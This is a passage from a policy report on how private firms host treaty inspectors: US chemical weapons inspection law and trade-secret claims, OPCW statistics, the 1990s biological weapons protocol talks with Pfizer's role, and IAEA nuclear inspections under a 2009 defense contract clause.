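The two sections are consistent if the ban applies only once the owner has consented or a judge has issued a warrant. On that reading, a plant manager can legally refuse consent when BIS telephones, but she breaks the law if she locks the gate when officials return with a warrant. She would also break it if she agreed to an inspection and then deliberately delayed it. A company can therefore insist that a judge decide whether to allow an inspection, but it must obey the decision.

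The wording could also be read to mean that the ban applies as soon as the National Authority authorizes an inspection. The Act requires this authorization for every inspection, and under the BIS rules it goes out with the first notice, before the company has answered. Declining to consent would then be an offense and the right to refuse would be worthless, so a court would probably reject that reading.

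For this treaty, Congress also ruled out the contract route, which Stockton and his co-authors had recommended for national security work. Under the Act, as published on govinfo, no one may be required, as a condition of a government contract or benefit, to waive a constitutional right for any purpose related to the treaty. A chemical company that sells to the Army can therefore still insist on a warrant.

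### What inspectors may not do

The Act limits inspections in several ways.

- Unless the treaty requires it, inspectors may not examine financial, pricing, personnel, research or patent data. Sales and marketing data are also excluded, apart from shipments, as are records that a company keeps to comply with environmental and workplace safety rules.
- The company decides whether its own staff, the inspectors or someone else present takes a sample. No sample may go to a laboratory outside the United States for analysis.
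- An FBI agent accompanies each inspection team at a private plant. Employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration may not come, so the company does not have to worry that a treaty visit will double as a pollution inspection.
- The President may refuse an inspection of any facility if he determines that it may threaten national security.

The last of these is a national security exclusion, the host government's reserved right to keep inspectors out of a place or activity for security reasons. This right belongs to the President, so a company cannot use it to protect an ordinary trade secret.

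To get a warrant for most plants, the government must show that the site has had "not more than 1" routine inspection that year. This permits a second inspection, so the BIS rules set the maximum at two a year. Schedule 3 plants and those making other organic chemicals also share a national limit of 20 inspections a year. BIS attributes these limits to the treaty, so they are not American exceptions. Schedule 1 plants have no fixed maximum, because the OPCW sets the frequency according to the risk.

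### One plant from notice to final report

Suppose a factory in Texas uses 40 metric tons a year of thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical that goes into inks and can also be turned into mustard gas. The OPCW has visited before, and the United States has signed a facility agreement with the OPCW for the site. Schedule 2 plants normally have one, unless the company and the OPCW agree it is unnecessary. Every Schedule 1 plant must have one, while lower-risk plants get one only if they ask.

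The facility agreement lists which areas, equipment, computers, records and samples inspectors may and may not examine. The factory's owner is not a party to it, but could help American officials prepare for the negotiations, observe the talks as far as practicable and comment before the agreement became final. This gave the owner more influence than Aerojet appears to have had when the START governments redrew the boundary of its Sacramento site.

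A routine visit could then go as follows.

1. The OPCW notifies the United States at 9 a.m. on Monday. The factory receives written notice by 3 p.m. and has until 7 p.m. to consent, which it does.
2. A BIS advance team arrives on Tuesday to help the factory prepare. The factory does not have to pay for this.
3. The inspectors arrive with their escorts at 9 a.m. on Wednesday. Managers brief them for up to three hours on safety, the layout of the site and the chemicals there.
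4. From noon, the inspectors have up to 96 hours to tour the storage tanks, reactors, laboratories and waste areas, interview employees and read records from the start of the previous year. They might compare purchases of thiodiglycol with the amount of ink produced, to see whether any is missing.
5. The inspection ends by noon on Sunday. By noon on Monday, the inspectors go over their written preliminary findings with BIS and the factory's staff.
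6. After the OPCW sends its final report, BIS passes it to the factory, which has at least seven working days to comment. BIS also sends a letter listing anything the factory needs to correct, such as a mistake in its declaration.

If the inspectors ask for something unexpected, such as access to a laboratory in another building, the leader of the BIS team decides whether the request is reasonable. The company cannot simply veto it, because its consent covers any area or record the inspectors need for their job. The company must tell BIS about export-controlled military technology, which nobody may reveal to the inspectors without the government's permission.

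The factory must report within 90 days what the visit cost it, including staff time and any lost production. The inspection rules do not provide for repayment of these costs, although the Defense Department had reimbursed General Dynamics for hosting Soviet inspectors.

### Who pays for a leaked secret

Suppose a year later, a foreign company starts selling ink made by the Texas factory's secret process. The 1998 Act stops the United States from simply blaming the inspector or the OPCW, as Carnahan had feared, and makes it easier for the Texas company to prove its case.

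The company can sue the United States for taking its property even if an OPCW inspector leaked the information, because the Act treats inspectors' actions under the treaty as the government's own actions for a public purpose. Under the text on govinfo, the government also cannot claim sovereign immunity, the principle that a state may not be sued without its consent.

The company must first give a year's notice, during which the National Authority seeks redress through diplomacy and other means. The company then has to make a *prima facie* case (one strong enough to succeed if nobody rebuts it) that an inspector or OPCW official disclosed or took its information without authorization. If it does, the government has to disprove the claim. The court considers how valuable the information was, how easily others could have got it and whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable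 time after the inspection.

The timing of the foreign ink would therefore help the company, but it might not be enough. The government could point out that a former employee had joined the foreign firm, or that an old patent described most of the process. The company would have a stronger case if it could show that an inspector had asked about a particular step and that the foreign firm had copied it.

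The Act also allows claims for other damage. If an inspector carelessly broke a valve and stopped production, the company could sue in a federal district court. The INF Treaty itself gave contractors hosting Soviet inspectors no comparable protection.

When the United States has to pay, it is supposed to recover the money. The attorney general can sue an inspector's home country if it directed the inspector's actions and refuses to reimburse the United States. The inspector, and any foreign company that knowingly encouraged the leak, face sanctions for at least ten years, including a ban on loans from American banks. A country that helped faces sanctions for at least five years, although the President can waive them. These penalties could deter a government from using an inspector as a spy, but only if someone can trace the leak.

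According to govinfo, the Act also generally exempts confidential business information from release under the Freedom of Information Act when American officials acquire it under the treaty. A competitor therefore usually cannot get the factory's declaration by filing a request.

These terms are far more generous than any known to have been offered to Hercules or General Dynamics. But the company must still wait at least a year before suing, and compensation cannot make its process secret again. No claim under this part of the Act appears to be on the public record, so it is unclear how well these provisions would work.

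### How often inspectors come

Inspectors rarely visit most declared plants. The OPCW (2025) counted 5,072 industrial sites open to inspection in 80 countries at the end of 2024. Its inspectors made 200 visits that year. The last column below shows how long it would take at that rate to make as many visits as there are sites.

| Type of plant, worldwide | Open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Years to cover them all |
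|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 |
| Other organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 | 32 |

The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, during the pandemic, but had recovered to 200 by 2024. It was also 200 in 2025, across 39 countries. The OPCW planned 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. The UK government supported the return to 241 in its *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026). But in March 2026 the Director-General warned that the 2026 plan might not be feasible because of security conditions, rising travel costs and restrictions in several countries.

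Money could also be a problem. Late payments by member states forced the OPCW to draw €3 million from its working capital in 2025. Koblentz wrote in *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026) that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. It is unclear whether this will affect industry inspections.

Inspectors mostly find problems with paperwork. In 2024 they recorded no "uncertainties", though 11 visits raised issues that needed further attention. After 108 visits, more than half the total, they recommended that declarations include more information. Three visits were to plants that were open to inspection only because of mistakes in their declarations. This record is consistent with an industry that follows the rules. It is weaker evidence that nobody is making chemical weapons, since a company or government could make them at a site it had not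 declared.

Much less is public about inspections in the United States. The President must report to Congress every year on their number, their cost to companies and any claims of lost trade secrets, but recent totals do not appear to be readily available. Under the legal limit, at most 20 of the 147 inspections in the two lowest-risk classes in 2024 could have been at American plants. There also appears to be no public count of warrants, so it is unclear how often companies have refused consent, if any ever have.

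No challenge inspection is known to have taken place since the treaty took effect in 1997, and according to the OPCW, no country requested one in 2024. The OPCW still trains for them, but it cannot start one itself. In March 2026 the Director-General said that he had no authority to act on his own initiative over allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war, and that no member had made a sufficiently substantiated request for further action. The American rule requiring a criminal warrant has therefore probably never been tested in practice.

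### Did the American exceptions weaken the treaty?

Arms control specialists have criticized the U.S. President's power to refuse inspections and the ban on sending samples abroad. The treaty lets a host state use managed access to protect secrets and makes some allowance for constitutional rights, but it gives governments no general right to refuse inspections on security grounds. If the United States claims such a right, other members can do the same. If a president refused a challenge inspection to protect a secret aircraft program, other countries could not tell whether the site was hiding nerve gas instead.

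The ban on exporting samples could make the results of an inspection less credible. A sample from an American plant could go only to laboratories in the United States, so a country that suspected the United States of cheating would have to rely on an American laboratory's analysis. By contrast, when Ukraine asked the OPCW in 2024 to examine a grenade and soil from a trench, two laboratories selected by the Director-General analyzed the samples independently, and both found a riot control agent. The OPCW has approved 30 laboratories in 25 countries for this kind of work.

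Defenders of the exceptions can argue that these make little difference to ordinary inspections. Inspectors took and analyzed samples on only six of their 200 industry visits in 2024, and they can do some analysis at the plant. No president is known to have used the power to refuse. A sample can also reveal much about how a company makes its product, and American courts would have trouble protecting that information once the sample was in a foreign laboratory. Congress might not have passed the Act without these protections, though this is impossible to prove.

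This defense works well for routine visits to declared plants but is less convincing for challenge inspections, where an independent analysis would matter most and a president would have the strongest reasons to refuse. No country has requested a challenge inspection, so the exceptions have probably done little visible harm so far, but they may have made inspecting the United States this way seem less worthwhile.

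### Inspections in China

Chinese companies receive OPCW inspectors too. Inspectors visited three plants in Shanghai and Jiangsu province from November 8 to 14, 2026, according to *上海江苏三企业通过禁止化学武器组织现场视察* (2026), an announcement by China's industry ministry (MIIT). One was a Schedule 3 plant run by a Mitsubishi Gas Chemical company in Shanghai. The other two, Changshu Xinte Chemical and Zhangjiagang Beixing Chemical, were in the "other organic chemicals" class. The ministry reported that all three passed, with declarations that matched their operations and no banned activities.

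These were the 23rd, 24th and 25th inspections of Chinese civilian industry in 2026, and they brought the total since China began carrying out the treaty to 567. The 25 inspections are about 12 percent of the number the OPCW had planned worldwide for the year. At least one of the commercial plants that China has opened to inspectors has a foreign company's name on it.

China regulates these plants under its 1995 rules on controlled chemicals, which require companies to report what they produce and accept official supervision. MIIT did not say whether the three companies had been asked for consent or what would have happened if one had refused. Chinese officials do not generally need a judge's warrant for a regulatory inspection, so a company there is probably much less able to refuse than one in Texas.

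## Drug companies and biological weapons inspections, 1992 to 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 treaty, bans germ weapons but has no inspection system. Governments tried twice in the 1990s to set up inspections, and both efforts failed. First, the United States, Britain and Russia arranged visits to one another's laboratories and factories. Then the treaty's members negotiated a protocol, or addition to the treaty, that would have sent inspectors to sites around the world. The American chemical industry had supported the treaty banning chemical weapons, but drug companies fought an important part of the biological protocol, partly because of two Russian visits to Pfizer.

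### How Russian visitors came to American companies

In late 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the research director of a secret Soviet germ weapons laboratory, defected to Britain. His information led the American and British governments to confront Gorbachev, who invited their experts to visit. David Kelly, a British government microbiologist who took part in all the visits, writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that Gorbachev's invitation asked for nothing in return, but by late 1990 Soviet officials expected to visit Western sites too. To get something like a challenge inspection of a country they believed was cheating, the Americans and British had to open sites in their own countries, against which nobody had comparable evidence.

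The first visits, in January 1991, went badly. At Obolensk, Soviet officials kept the visitors out of the plague laboratories by claiming a quarantine. At Koltsova, technicians admitted working on smallpox, and their superiors then denied it. In December 1991, a Soviet team toured three government sites in the United States and a contractor in Pennsylvania that supplied vaccines to the military.

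In September 1992, the three governments issued a joint statement, known as the Trilateral Agreement, to set firmer terms for the visits. Russia agreed to open any non-military biological site at any time, as long as visitors respected commercial secrets. Rules agreed in May 1993 required each site to brief its visitors and have staff ready to discuss past work. They also limited recording and sampling, and introduced managed access. No American statute appears to have required private companies to take part.

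### Pfizer, February 1994

After American and British teams had visited four Russian sites, Russian teams came to Pfizer's plants at Vigo, Indiana, and Groton, Connecticut, in February 1994. According to Kelly, Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that it refused to let either visit proceed until Vice President Al Gore personally intervened. The government in effect relied on Pfizer's consent, obtained under political pressure, though it is unclear what Gore said or whether he offered the company anything.

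At Vigo, the Russians saw the remains of an American program from the Second World War to grow anthrax in bulk and fill weapons with it. The equipment was plainly from the 1940s and had fallen into disrepair, but nobody had paid to demolish it. They visited Groton a week later. The American and British reports on the trilateral visits are classified, and little is public about what the Russians saw at Groton.

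Pfizer had 48 hours' notice of each visit. Kelly thought this was closer to a surprise for a private company than for the Russian institutes, which had clearly prepared. He praised Pfizer's professionalism and wrote that it allowed considerable access. He thought the visits were uncomfortable but unlikely to have harmed the company's commercial interests. He was a weapons inspector, though, and may have underestimated what a rival drug maker could learn. He wrote that the dispute sent "shock waves" through the American drug industry, which still felt them eight years later.

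A Russian visit to Evans Medical in Liverpool in March 1994 caused much less trouble. The Russians suspected the company of making anthrax, but it had in fact packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops in the Gulf War. Advisers from the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence helped the company, which handled the Russians' requests comfortably. Good preparation may explain the difference, but Evans may also have had fewer secrets to protect.

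### Why the visits stopped

Kelly attributes the end of the trilateral visits more to Russia's refusal to open its military laboratories or fully account for its past program than to Pfizer's resistance. The two sides had also argued over site boundaries. The plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organizations that the visitors wanted to see. The Russians would allow visits to them only if the visitors gave up other sites from their quota of four.

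Later rules limited visits to two days. David Franz, an American military scientist, described the October 1994 talks in Moscow in an interview with the Virtual Biosecurity Center (2011). The negotiators bargained over how many laboratories each side could visit, how many inspectors could come and what a host could cover up. They sent Franz and a Russian colonel into another room to settle a scientific passage, which took about 20 minutes, but the larger disputes remained. In April 1996, the Russian foreign minister wrote to the US secretary of state about the process and got no reply.

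### What the drug industry would accept

Negotiations on the protocol began in Geneva in 1995. The draft had three main parts: yearly declarations of certain sites, routine visits to some of them, and investigations of alleged violations. PhRMA, the trade association for large American drug companies, accepted investigations but opposed routine visits. It set out this position in a joint paper with the Federation of American Scientists, which considered the visits essential (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000, *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*).

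An investigation would require evidence and a vote by the protocol's executive council, so an innocent company could expect to avoid one, but routine visits would go mostly to innocent companies. *U.S. Government Concerns With A Compliance Protocol* (Brown, 2021) reproduces a letter in which the heads of three industry associations described visits to clarify a declaration as "low-threshold challenge inspections".

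The two groups did agree that each plant's manager, rather than the government, should decide what visitors could see, and that companies should approve declarations about their own plants. These protections would have given drug companies more control than chemical companies have, because the government's team leader decides whether an inspector's request at a chemical plant is reasonable.

The industry had three main worries.

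- **Microbial strains.** Roger Majak of the Commerce Department explained the problem at a September 2000 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Government Reform's *The Biological Weapon Convention* (2001). A chemical company's secret is often a catalyst or a production technique, which it can keep from inspectors fairly easily. A biological company's secret may be in the genes of a microbe, and anyone who takes a sample can grow more. A 1999 law warned that the loss of a single strain could cost billions of dollars.
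- **Process secrets.** The layout of a production line can show how a company gets more product from its equipment, and the plant's total capacity can show how large a market it expects.
- **False accusations.** Inspectors might mistake legitimate work for a weapons program, and a drug company depends on its reputation. Cuba had accused the United States in 1997 of attacking it with a crop pest. The US government persuaded other countries that this was untrue, but a single firm would have found it harder to clear its name.

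The worry about strains was a weak argument against routine visits, because the draft banned sampling during these visits and let the plant decide what access to give. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, confirmed both points at a July 2001 hearing recorded in the House Committee on Government Reform's *Biological Weapons Convention Protocols* (2002). Inspectors were more likely to take samples during investigations, and PhRMA had accepted investigations. The worries about process secrets and reputation were harder to answer, because a visitor can learn from seeing a production line, and a company that covers equipment may look guilty.

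Jack Brock of the General Accounting Office told the 2000 hearing that the seven inspected chemical companies his office visited all believed they had protected their secrets by screening documents and covering equipment. None reported bad publicity, and they reported costs of about $6,000 to $107,000 per inspection. Brock stressed that seven was a very small sample. The hearing's chairman, Christopher Shays, had also invited PhRMA, which declined, and he publicly regretted its "timidity".

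### Trial visits

Trial visits to drug companies could have shown how serious these risks were. The Defense Department held one at a vaccine facility in October 1995. Susan Koch, a department official, said it had underscored how hard such technology was to inspect. The 1999 law called for more trials with industry, but in July 2001 Mahley told Congress that the government had held no official trial at a drug company. Publishing useful results would have revealed to the host's competitors what the visitors had learned.

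Brown, a Commerce Department official, describes a trial visit to a government-owned facility that had to provide access while protecting business secrets. The visitors learned a limited amount of proprietary information. They also became more suspicious of areas they could not enter, even though the hosts offered other ways to answer their questions. The trial's organizers concluded that it was "almost impossible" to show that a site had done no weapons work and never would.

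The results were also politically disputed. Alan Zelicoff, a scientist at Sandia National Laboratories, told Congress in June 2001 that junior White House staff had tried to suppress the findings of mock inspections. Mahley called this Zelicoff's perception and did not confirm it, but agreed that activities at government sites had revealed ambiguities. CSIS, a Washington research institute, later brought together more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers to plan trials at company sites.

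### What a clean fermenter proves

Chemical inspectors can check declared products and quantities. The economics of production limits the number of plants that make the main ingredients of chemical weapons, and those plants need recognizable equipment to handle toxic and corrosive materials. Inspectors can compare a plant's purchases with its output, as in the example of the Texas ink factory.

This method does not work for microbes, because they multiply. By Brown's figures, an *E. coli* bacterium weighs a trillionth of a gram and can reproduce every 15 minutes. With enough food and space, one cell would become about a gram of bacteria in ten hours, after 40 doublings. An inspector could count every vial in the freezer and still not know how much bacteria the plant had grown the week before.

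Inspectors also cannot tell from the equipment alone whether a plant is making weapons. A fermenter is a tank for growing microbes, and Mahley told Congress that the same one could make a vaccine one day and a weapon the next. Breweries and bakeries use similar equipment. A modern plant can sterilize itself within hours, and industry officials told Seachrist, a reporter for BioWorld, that a quick flush with bleach could remove the evidence before a scheduled visit.

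A clean inspection may prove little. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a plant is making weapons, and that such a plant could clean up well enough to pass 95 percent of inspections. A plant that isn't making weapons always passes. After a clean inspection, the chance that the plant is making weapons falls only from 10 percent to about 9.5 percent. If inspectors were instead looking for a missile stage, and their measurements would miss a hidden one only 1 percent of the time, the same 10 percent chance would fall to about 0.1 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real difference. A fermenter's contents can be changed by the next morning, whereas a missile stage stays the same size, which is why a tape measure was enough at Magna.

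At a 2001 hearing, Edward Lacey, a State Department verification official, blamed the wording of the biological weapons treaty for making it hard to verify. He argued that because the treaty permits work with dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes, violations depend on intent. James Leonard, a former American arms control ambassador, answered that the chemical and nuclear treaties also depend on intent, yet inspectors can check them reasonably well. Leonard was right about the wording, though he agreed that biology was much harder to verify. The small quantities involved and the ease of cleaning up explain that difficulty better than the wording does.

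Inspectors can still catch careless violators. At three of the Russian sites, Kelly and his colleagues saw signs of weapons work, such as aerosol test chambers and space for weapons-filling lines. In Iraq, UN inspectors found far more material for growing microbes than the country needed, and officials claimed that someone had added a zero to the order by mistake. The main benefit drug companies could expect from visits was clearing their names, but an inspection may do little to show that a plant is innocent.

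### The American rejection

On July 25, 2001, Mahley told the other delegations in Geneva that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives several reasons besides the risk to companies. Thousands or even tens of thousands of American sites might be relevant to the treaty, and the list would keep changing. Declarations could expose weaknesses in American defenses against germ weapons. Some countries wanted to use the protocol to weaken controls on exports of sensitive technology. Mahley also doubted that the Senate would approve the protocol.

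Kelly calls the reaction of Pfizer, and later of PhRMA, "a contributory factor" in the American decision. That seems about right. Mahley described the Defense Department and the drug industry as the two American stakeholders, and said the government had consulted the industry since the talks began. But Lacey testified that since 1992, two years before the Russians visited Pfizer, the government had consistently doubted that any protocol could make the treaty verifiable. Mahley also told Congress that exempting drug companies would probably make little difference to the draft, although he opposed an exemption. If industry had been the only obstacle, Washington could have pushed for an exemption, but that would not have protected military research or export controls.

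The drug industry may have influenced the draft protocol more than the U.S. decision to reject it. The industry wanted companies to control what visitors saw, and the draft gave them much of that control on routine visits. The United States then rejected the protocol partly because these visits would reveal so little. The Defense Department also wanted protections for its own sites, so drug companies were not solely responsible for the limits on these visits.

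Other governments weighed the same problems differently. *US Jeopardises BWC Protocol* (Rissanen, 2001) reports that more than 40 delegations had welcomed the draft as a basis for finishing the talks. They included European countries with large drug industries of their own. Leonard argued that even a weak protocol would deter some cheats, because they could never rule out being exposed by a defector. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) called the American decision a huge mistake based on illogical assessments. The protocol's supporters had a reasonable case that imperfect inspections were better than none, but they could not show how often inspections would catch anyone.

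American drug companies also had less to lose than chemical companies if their country stayed out. Under the chemical treaty, American producers risked losing foreign customers if the United States did not join. The draft biological protocol only provided for a future conference to consider banning exports to countries outside it, and the United States opposed even that provision.

The talks collapsed after Mahley's speech. In December 2001, less than two hours before a conference of the treaty's members was due to end, the United States proposed abolishing the negotiating group (Rissanen 2002, *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*). The conference then adjourned for almost a year. Members have since resumed discussing verification, but Dando and Whitby (2025), who had worked to strengthen the treaty since the 1990s, thought rapid progress unlikely.

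## Nuclear inspections and the defense contract clause of 2009

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected nuclear sites in the United States since 1981, although the United States was not required to let it in. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires countries without nuclear weapons to let the IAEA check that they are not using civilian nuclear material to make nuclear weapons. It does not require this of the five countries it recognizes as nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States). But all five have signed "voluntary offer" agreements that open some of their sites to the IAEA, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

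The United States openly has thousands of nuclear weapons, so these inspections are meant to show fairness rather than the absence of weapons. A reactor operator in a country without nuclear weapons has to keep records for inspectors, host them and risk its trade secrets, and it could reasonably complain if its American competitors did not. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, explains in its *Additional Protocol to the U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement* that the United States wanted to accept "the same burdens on its commercial nuclear industry". The United States accepted Soviet inspectors at Magna to get Americans into one particular factory, whereas American nuclear companies host inspectors to help persuade the rest of the world to do the same.

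### About 300 sites listed, about 20 inspected

Under the American agreement, which took effect in 1980, the United States gives the IAEA a list of facilities that have no direct national security significance. The IAEA may select sites from the list but does not have to inspect any of them. The list has nearly 300 entries, according to the NRC's *IAEA Safeguards*. Private companies run many of the facilities. The NRC's *U.S. Facilities Eligible for IAEA Safeguards* (2018) begins with the two reactors of Arkansas Nuclear One, which Entergy Operations runs in Russellville.

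The NRC, rather than the company, nominates a nuclear plant for the list when the company applies for a license to build it. Federal agencies check whether the plant is connected with national security work. If it is not, the State Department sends the updated list to Congress and, if Congress does not object, to the IAEA. The United States can remove a plant from the list whenever it sees fit.

The IAEA has made more than 700 inspections at about 20 of the listed sites, according to *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*, a conference paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the NRC. That averages about 35 inspections per selected site, while more than 90 percent of the listed sites have had none. Selection could be demanding for a site, since the IAEA was inspecting four American facilities every month in 2006, according to DTIRP, the Defense Department's inspection readiness program.

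NRC pages differ slightly on how many of the inspected sites held its licenses. One lists twelve, and another lists thirteen, including six power reactors and five plants that made low-enriched fuel, all inspected at various times between 1980 and 2005. According to the NRC, four licensed facilities now send the IAEA accounting data on their nuclear material, but this does not mean they host inspectors. Routine inspections of licensed plants may therefore have ended about two decades ago.

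The IAEA probably has little reason to do more. A country that already makes nuclear weapons gains little by secretly diverting uranium from a power company, and its agreement may let it withdraw material from inspection anyway. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that material in the selected facilities of the five nuclear powers had either stayed in peaceful use or been withdrawn from inspection as the agreements allowed.

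### The Additional Protocol and its exclusion

The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in 1991 showed that inspectors could check a country's declared material and still miss a bomb project elsewhere. The IAEA's board responded in May 1997 with a model for an Additional Protocol, which gives the agency more information and wider access. The American version took effect on January 6, 2009. Congress had already stated in the U.S. Code that accepting it was "completely voluntary" for the United States.

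Under the Protocol, companies that have never run a reactor may have to report the mining of uranium and thorium, the manufacture or export of certain equipment, or research on the nuclear fuel cycle (the steps from mining uranium to disposing of used fuel). The IAEA can then ask for "complementary access", a short-notice visit to check that a declaration is correct and complete or to resolve a question about it.

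The United States accepted the whole model text but added a national security exclusion. It does not have to apply the Protocol where this would give the IAEA access to "activities with direct national security significance" or to related places and information. It may choose managed access for such activities instead of keeping inspectors out.

Unlike the President's power to refuse chemical inspections, this exclusion is part of the international agreement, so the United States can use it without violating that agreement. It also undermines the purpose of inspections less, since nobody expects the IAEA to prove that the United States has no nuclear weapons. A country without nuclear weapons could hardly have the same exclusion, because it could use it to hide a bomb program.

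Congress added further protections.

- American officials must accompany IAEA inspectors at all times, and no national of a country that the State Department lists as supporting terrorism may come to inspect, under the U.S. Code.
- The President must have each site's vulnerabilities assessed at least every five years.
- Nothing in the law permits anyone to give the IAEA classified information, according to the U.S. Code's *Protection of National Security Information and Activities*.
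- The national security exclusion also applies to environmental sampling, according to govinfo. This matters because dust or water from one building may contain traces of work in another.

*22 USC 8122* protects business data in much the same way as the law on chemical inspections, with a similar exception for anything the Protocol requires. That exception weakens the protection for research because the Protocol requires companies to report fuel-cycle research, though a laboratory's unrelated research should still be protected.

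### Licenses and regulations

Two sets of federal rules turn the government's promise to the IAEA into duties for companies. The NRC's rules, 10 CFR Part 75, cover the companies it licenses. The Commerce Department's rules, which begin at 15 CFR Part 781, cover other private companies, such as makers of uranium enrichment equipment.

Licensing gives the government an unusually strong hold on a company. A power company that defies the NRC risks more than a fine, because it cannot legally run a reactor without a license. Hanks's *Impact of Selection of a Nuclear Facility in the United States* explains that, under Part 75, a licensed plant selected by the IAEA must complete a detailed questionnaire about its design. If the IAEA wants complementary access, the NRC contacts the plant immediately and sends a representative to help the plant protect classified and proprietary information.

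An unlicensed manufacturer has no such permit to lose, so the government relies on the law that carries out the Protocol. That law's chapter in the U.S. Code has sections on consent and warrants, prohibited acts and penalties, much like the chemical weapons law. The NRC says every facility that reports under the Protocol is "required to permit" access, but the section on warrants suggests that some companies can still make the government seek a warrant first.

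### What the contract clause requires

On January 15, 2009, nine days after the Protocol took effect, the Defense Department added a clause to its contracting rulebook, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement; U.S.-International Atomic Energy Agency Additional Protocol* (2009), a rule that received no comments in draft, put the clause into contracts for research or major weapons programs that involve fissionable or other radiological materials, or technology directly related to nuclear power.

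DFARS clause 252.204-7010, *Requirement for Contractor to Notify DoD if the Contractor's Activities are Subject* (2009), has eight paragraphs.

- Paragraph (a) applies when a contractor has to report any of its activities under the Protocol. The contractor must immediately notify the program manager, the official in charge of the defense project, in writing. The notice must describe where the defense work is in relation to the reportable work, and whether IAEA visitors could learn about one while inspecting the other. Past defense work counts too.
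- Under paragraph (b), the program manager either arranges a security assessment or gives the department's treaty office a written case for using the national security exclusion.
- Paragraph (c) covers the assessment. The department must give at least 30 days' notice and avoid disrupting the contractor's operations as far as practicable. The contractor must let the officials in and cooperate with them.
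- Under paragraph (d), the department tells the contractor what vulnerabilities it found, whether the site needs more security and whether the exclusion will apply.
- Paragraph (e) covers sites where the exclusion applies. There, the contractor "shall not grant access to IAEA inspectors".
- Paragraph (f) covers sites where it does not. There, the contractor must use managed access.
- Paragraph (g) bars the contractor from delaying its reports to the Commerce Department or the NRC while it waits for the Defense Department's answer.
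- Paragraph (h) is a flow-down, a term that obliges a contractor to put the same duty into its subcontracts. It applies to subcontracts that are subject to the Protocol. Because paragraph (h) has to be copied as well, the duty continues down the supply chain.

Paragraph (f) is badly worded. Read literally, it requires the contractor to use managed access to hide information "in the U.S. declaration", which the IAEA would already have. The department presumably meant for the contractor to keep inspectors from learning about the defense program while they check the declaration.

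### A laboratory beside a defense project

Suppose a company studies new materials for reactor fuel in one building. Next door, it is designing a small reactor for remote Army bases under a contract that contains the clause. The two buildings share a loading dock. On January 12, the company realizes it must include the fuel research in its yearly report, due at the Commerce Department by January 31.

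1. The company writes to the Army's program manager the same day and sends the contracting officer a copy. It explains that visitors to the fuel laboratory might see reactor parts on the dock.
2. On January 20, the program manager tells the company that officials will assess the site. Because of the 30-day rule, they cannot start before February 19.
3. The company still has to file its report by January 31. This is less risky than it sounds, because the report goes to the US government first. The yearly update is not due at the IAEA until May 15, so the Army has almost three months after the assessment begins to settle what inspectors may see.
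4. The officials find that a visitor could identify the reactor's cooling system from the parts on the dock. They could recommend a screen and a different entrance, or ask for the exclusion.

If the department decides that a screen is enough, the company has to prepare for managed access. *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2021), a guide from the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), explains that the IAEA makes such arrangements with the state, so the company cannot negotiate the terms on its own. The company would put up the screen, and American officials would keep the inspectors on the agreed route.

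If the department applies the exclusion, the company must turn IAEA inspectors away, even if it is willing to show them the fuel laboratory. The clause gives the company no right of appeal. The Protocol allows the exclusion only where inspectors would otherwise gain access to something sensitive, so closing the laboratory would be hard to justify if a screen could hide the sensitive item. But the United States decides unilaterally whether to apply the exclusion, and the IAEA would have trouble challenging that decision without knowing what was on the dock.

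The company might hire a smaller firm to test materials for the Army reactor. If that firm's subcontract is subject to the Protocol, it must contain the clause too. Otherwise, information the Army protects at the main site could still leak through the supplier.

### Whose secrets the clause protects

The 2009 clause deals with foreign inspectors at private companies, but it requires contractors to admit only Defense Department officials. The obligation to allow IAEA visits comes from the Protocol, the law that implements it, and NRC and Commerce Department regulations. Paragraph (f) governs how the contractor handles a visit that those rules require.

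The clause also does not waive the right to demand a warrant. In the contracts that Stockton and his co-authors had in mind in 1992, by contrast, a company would consent to inspections in advance. Copying the clause into contracts with AI developers would not, by itself, get a foreign inspector into their facilities.

The clause is meant to protect the government's secrets. In a 2021 paperwork estimate with the same title as the rule, the Department of Defense warned that collecting the information less often could compromise "sensitive defense information". The clause has no terms about the contractor's own trade secrets, so the company must rely on the limits in the law and on its escorts to protect them. It also provides no separate payment for screens, staff time or lost production, so a contractor would presumably have to recover those costs through the contract price.

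### How many notices, and whether the clause survives

The 2021 estimate was for at most ten notifications a year. Each would take the contractor about an hour, for a total cost of $810 a year across all contractors. The estimate covers only writing and sending the notices, not the much greater work of hosting a security assessment.

In 2018 the Department of Defense expected 300 notifications a year. It said the figure later fell to ten because it had worked with the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and the NRC to make sure contractors' reports went to the right agency. The drop is therefore not evidence that nuclear work beside defense projects has become rarer. The department's *Information Collection Requirement* (2024) repeated the figure of ten. There appears to be no public count of how many notifications led to an assessment or an exclusion.

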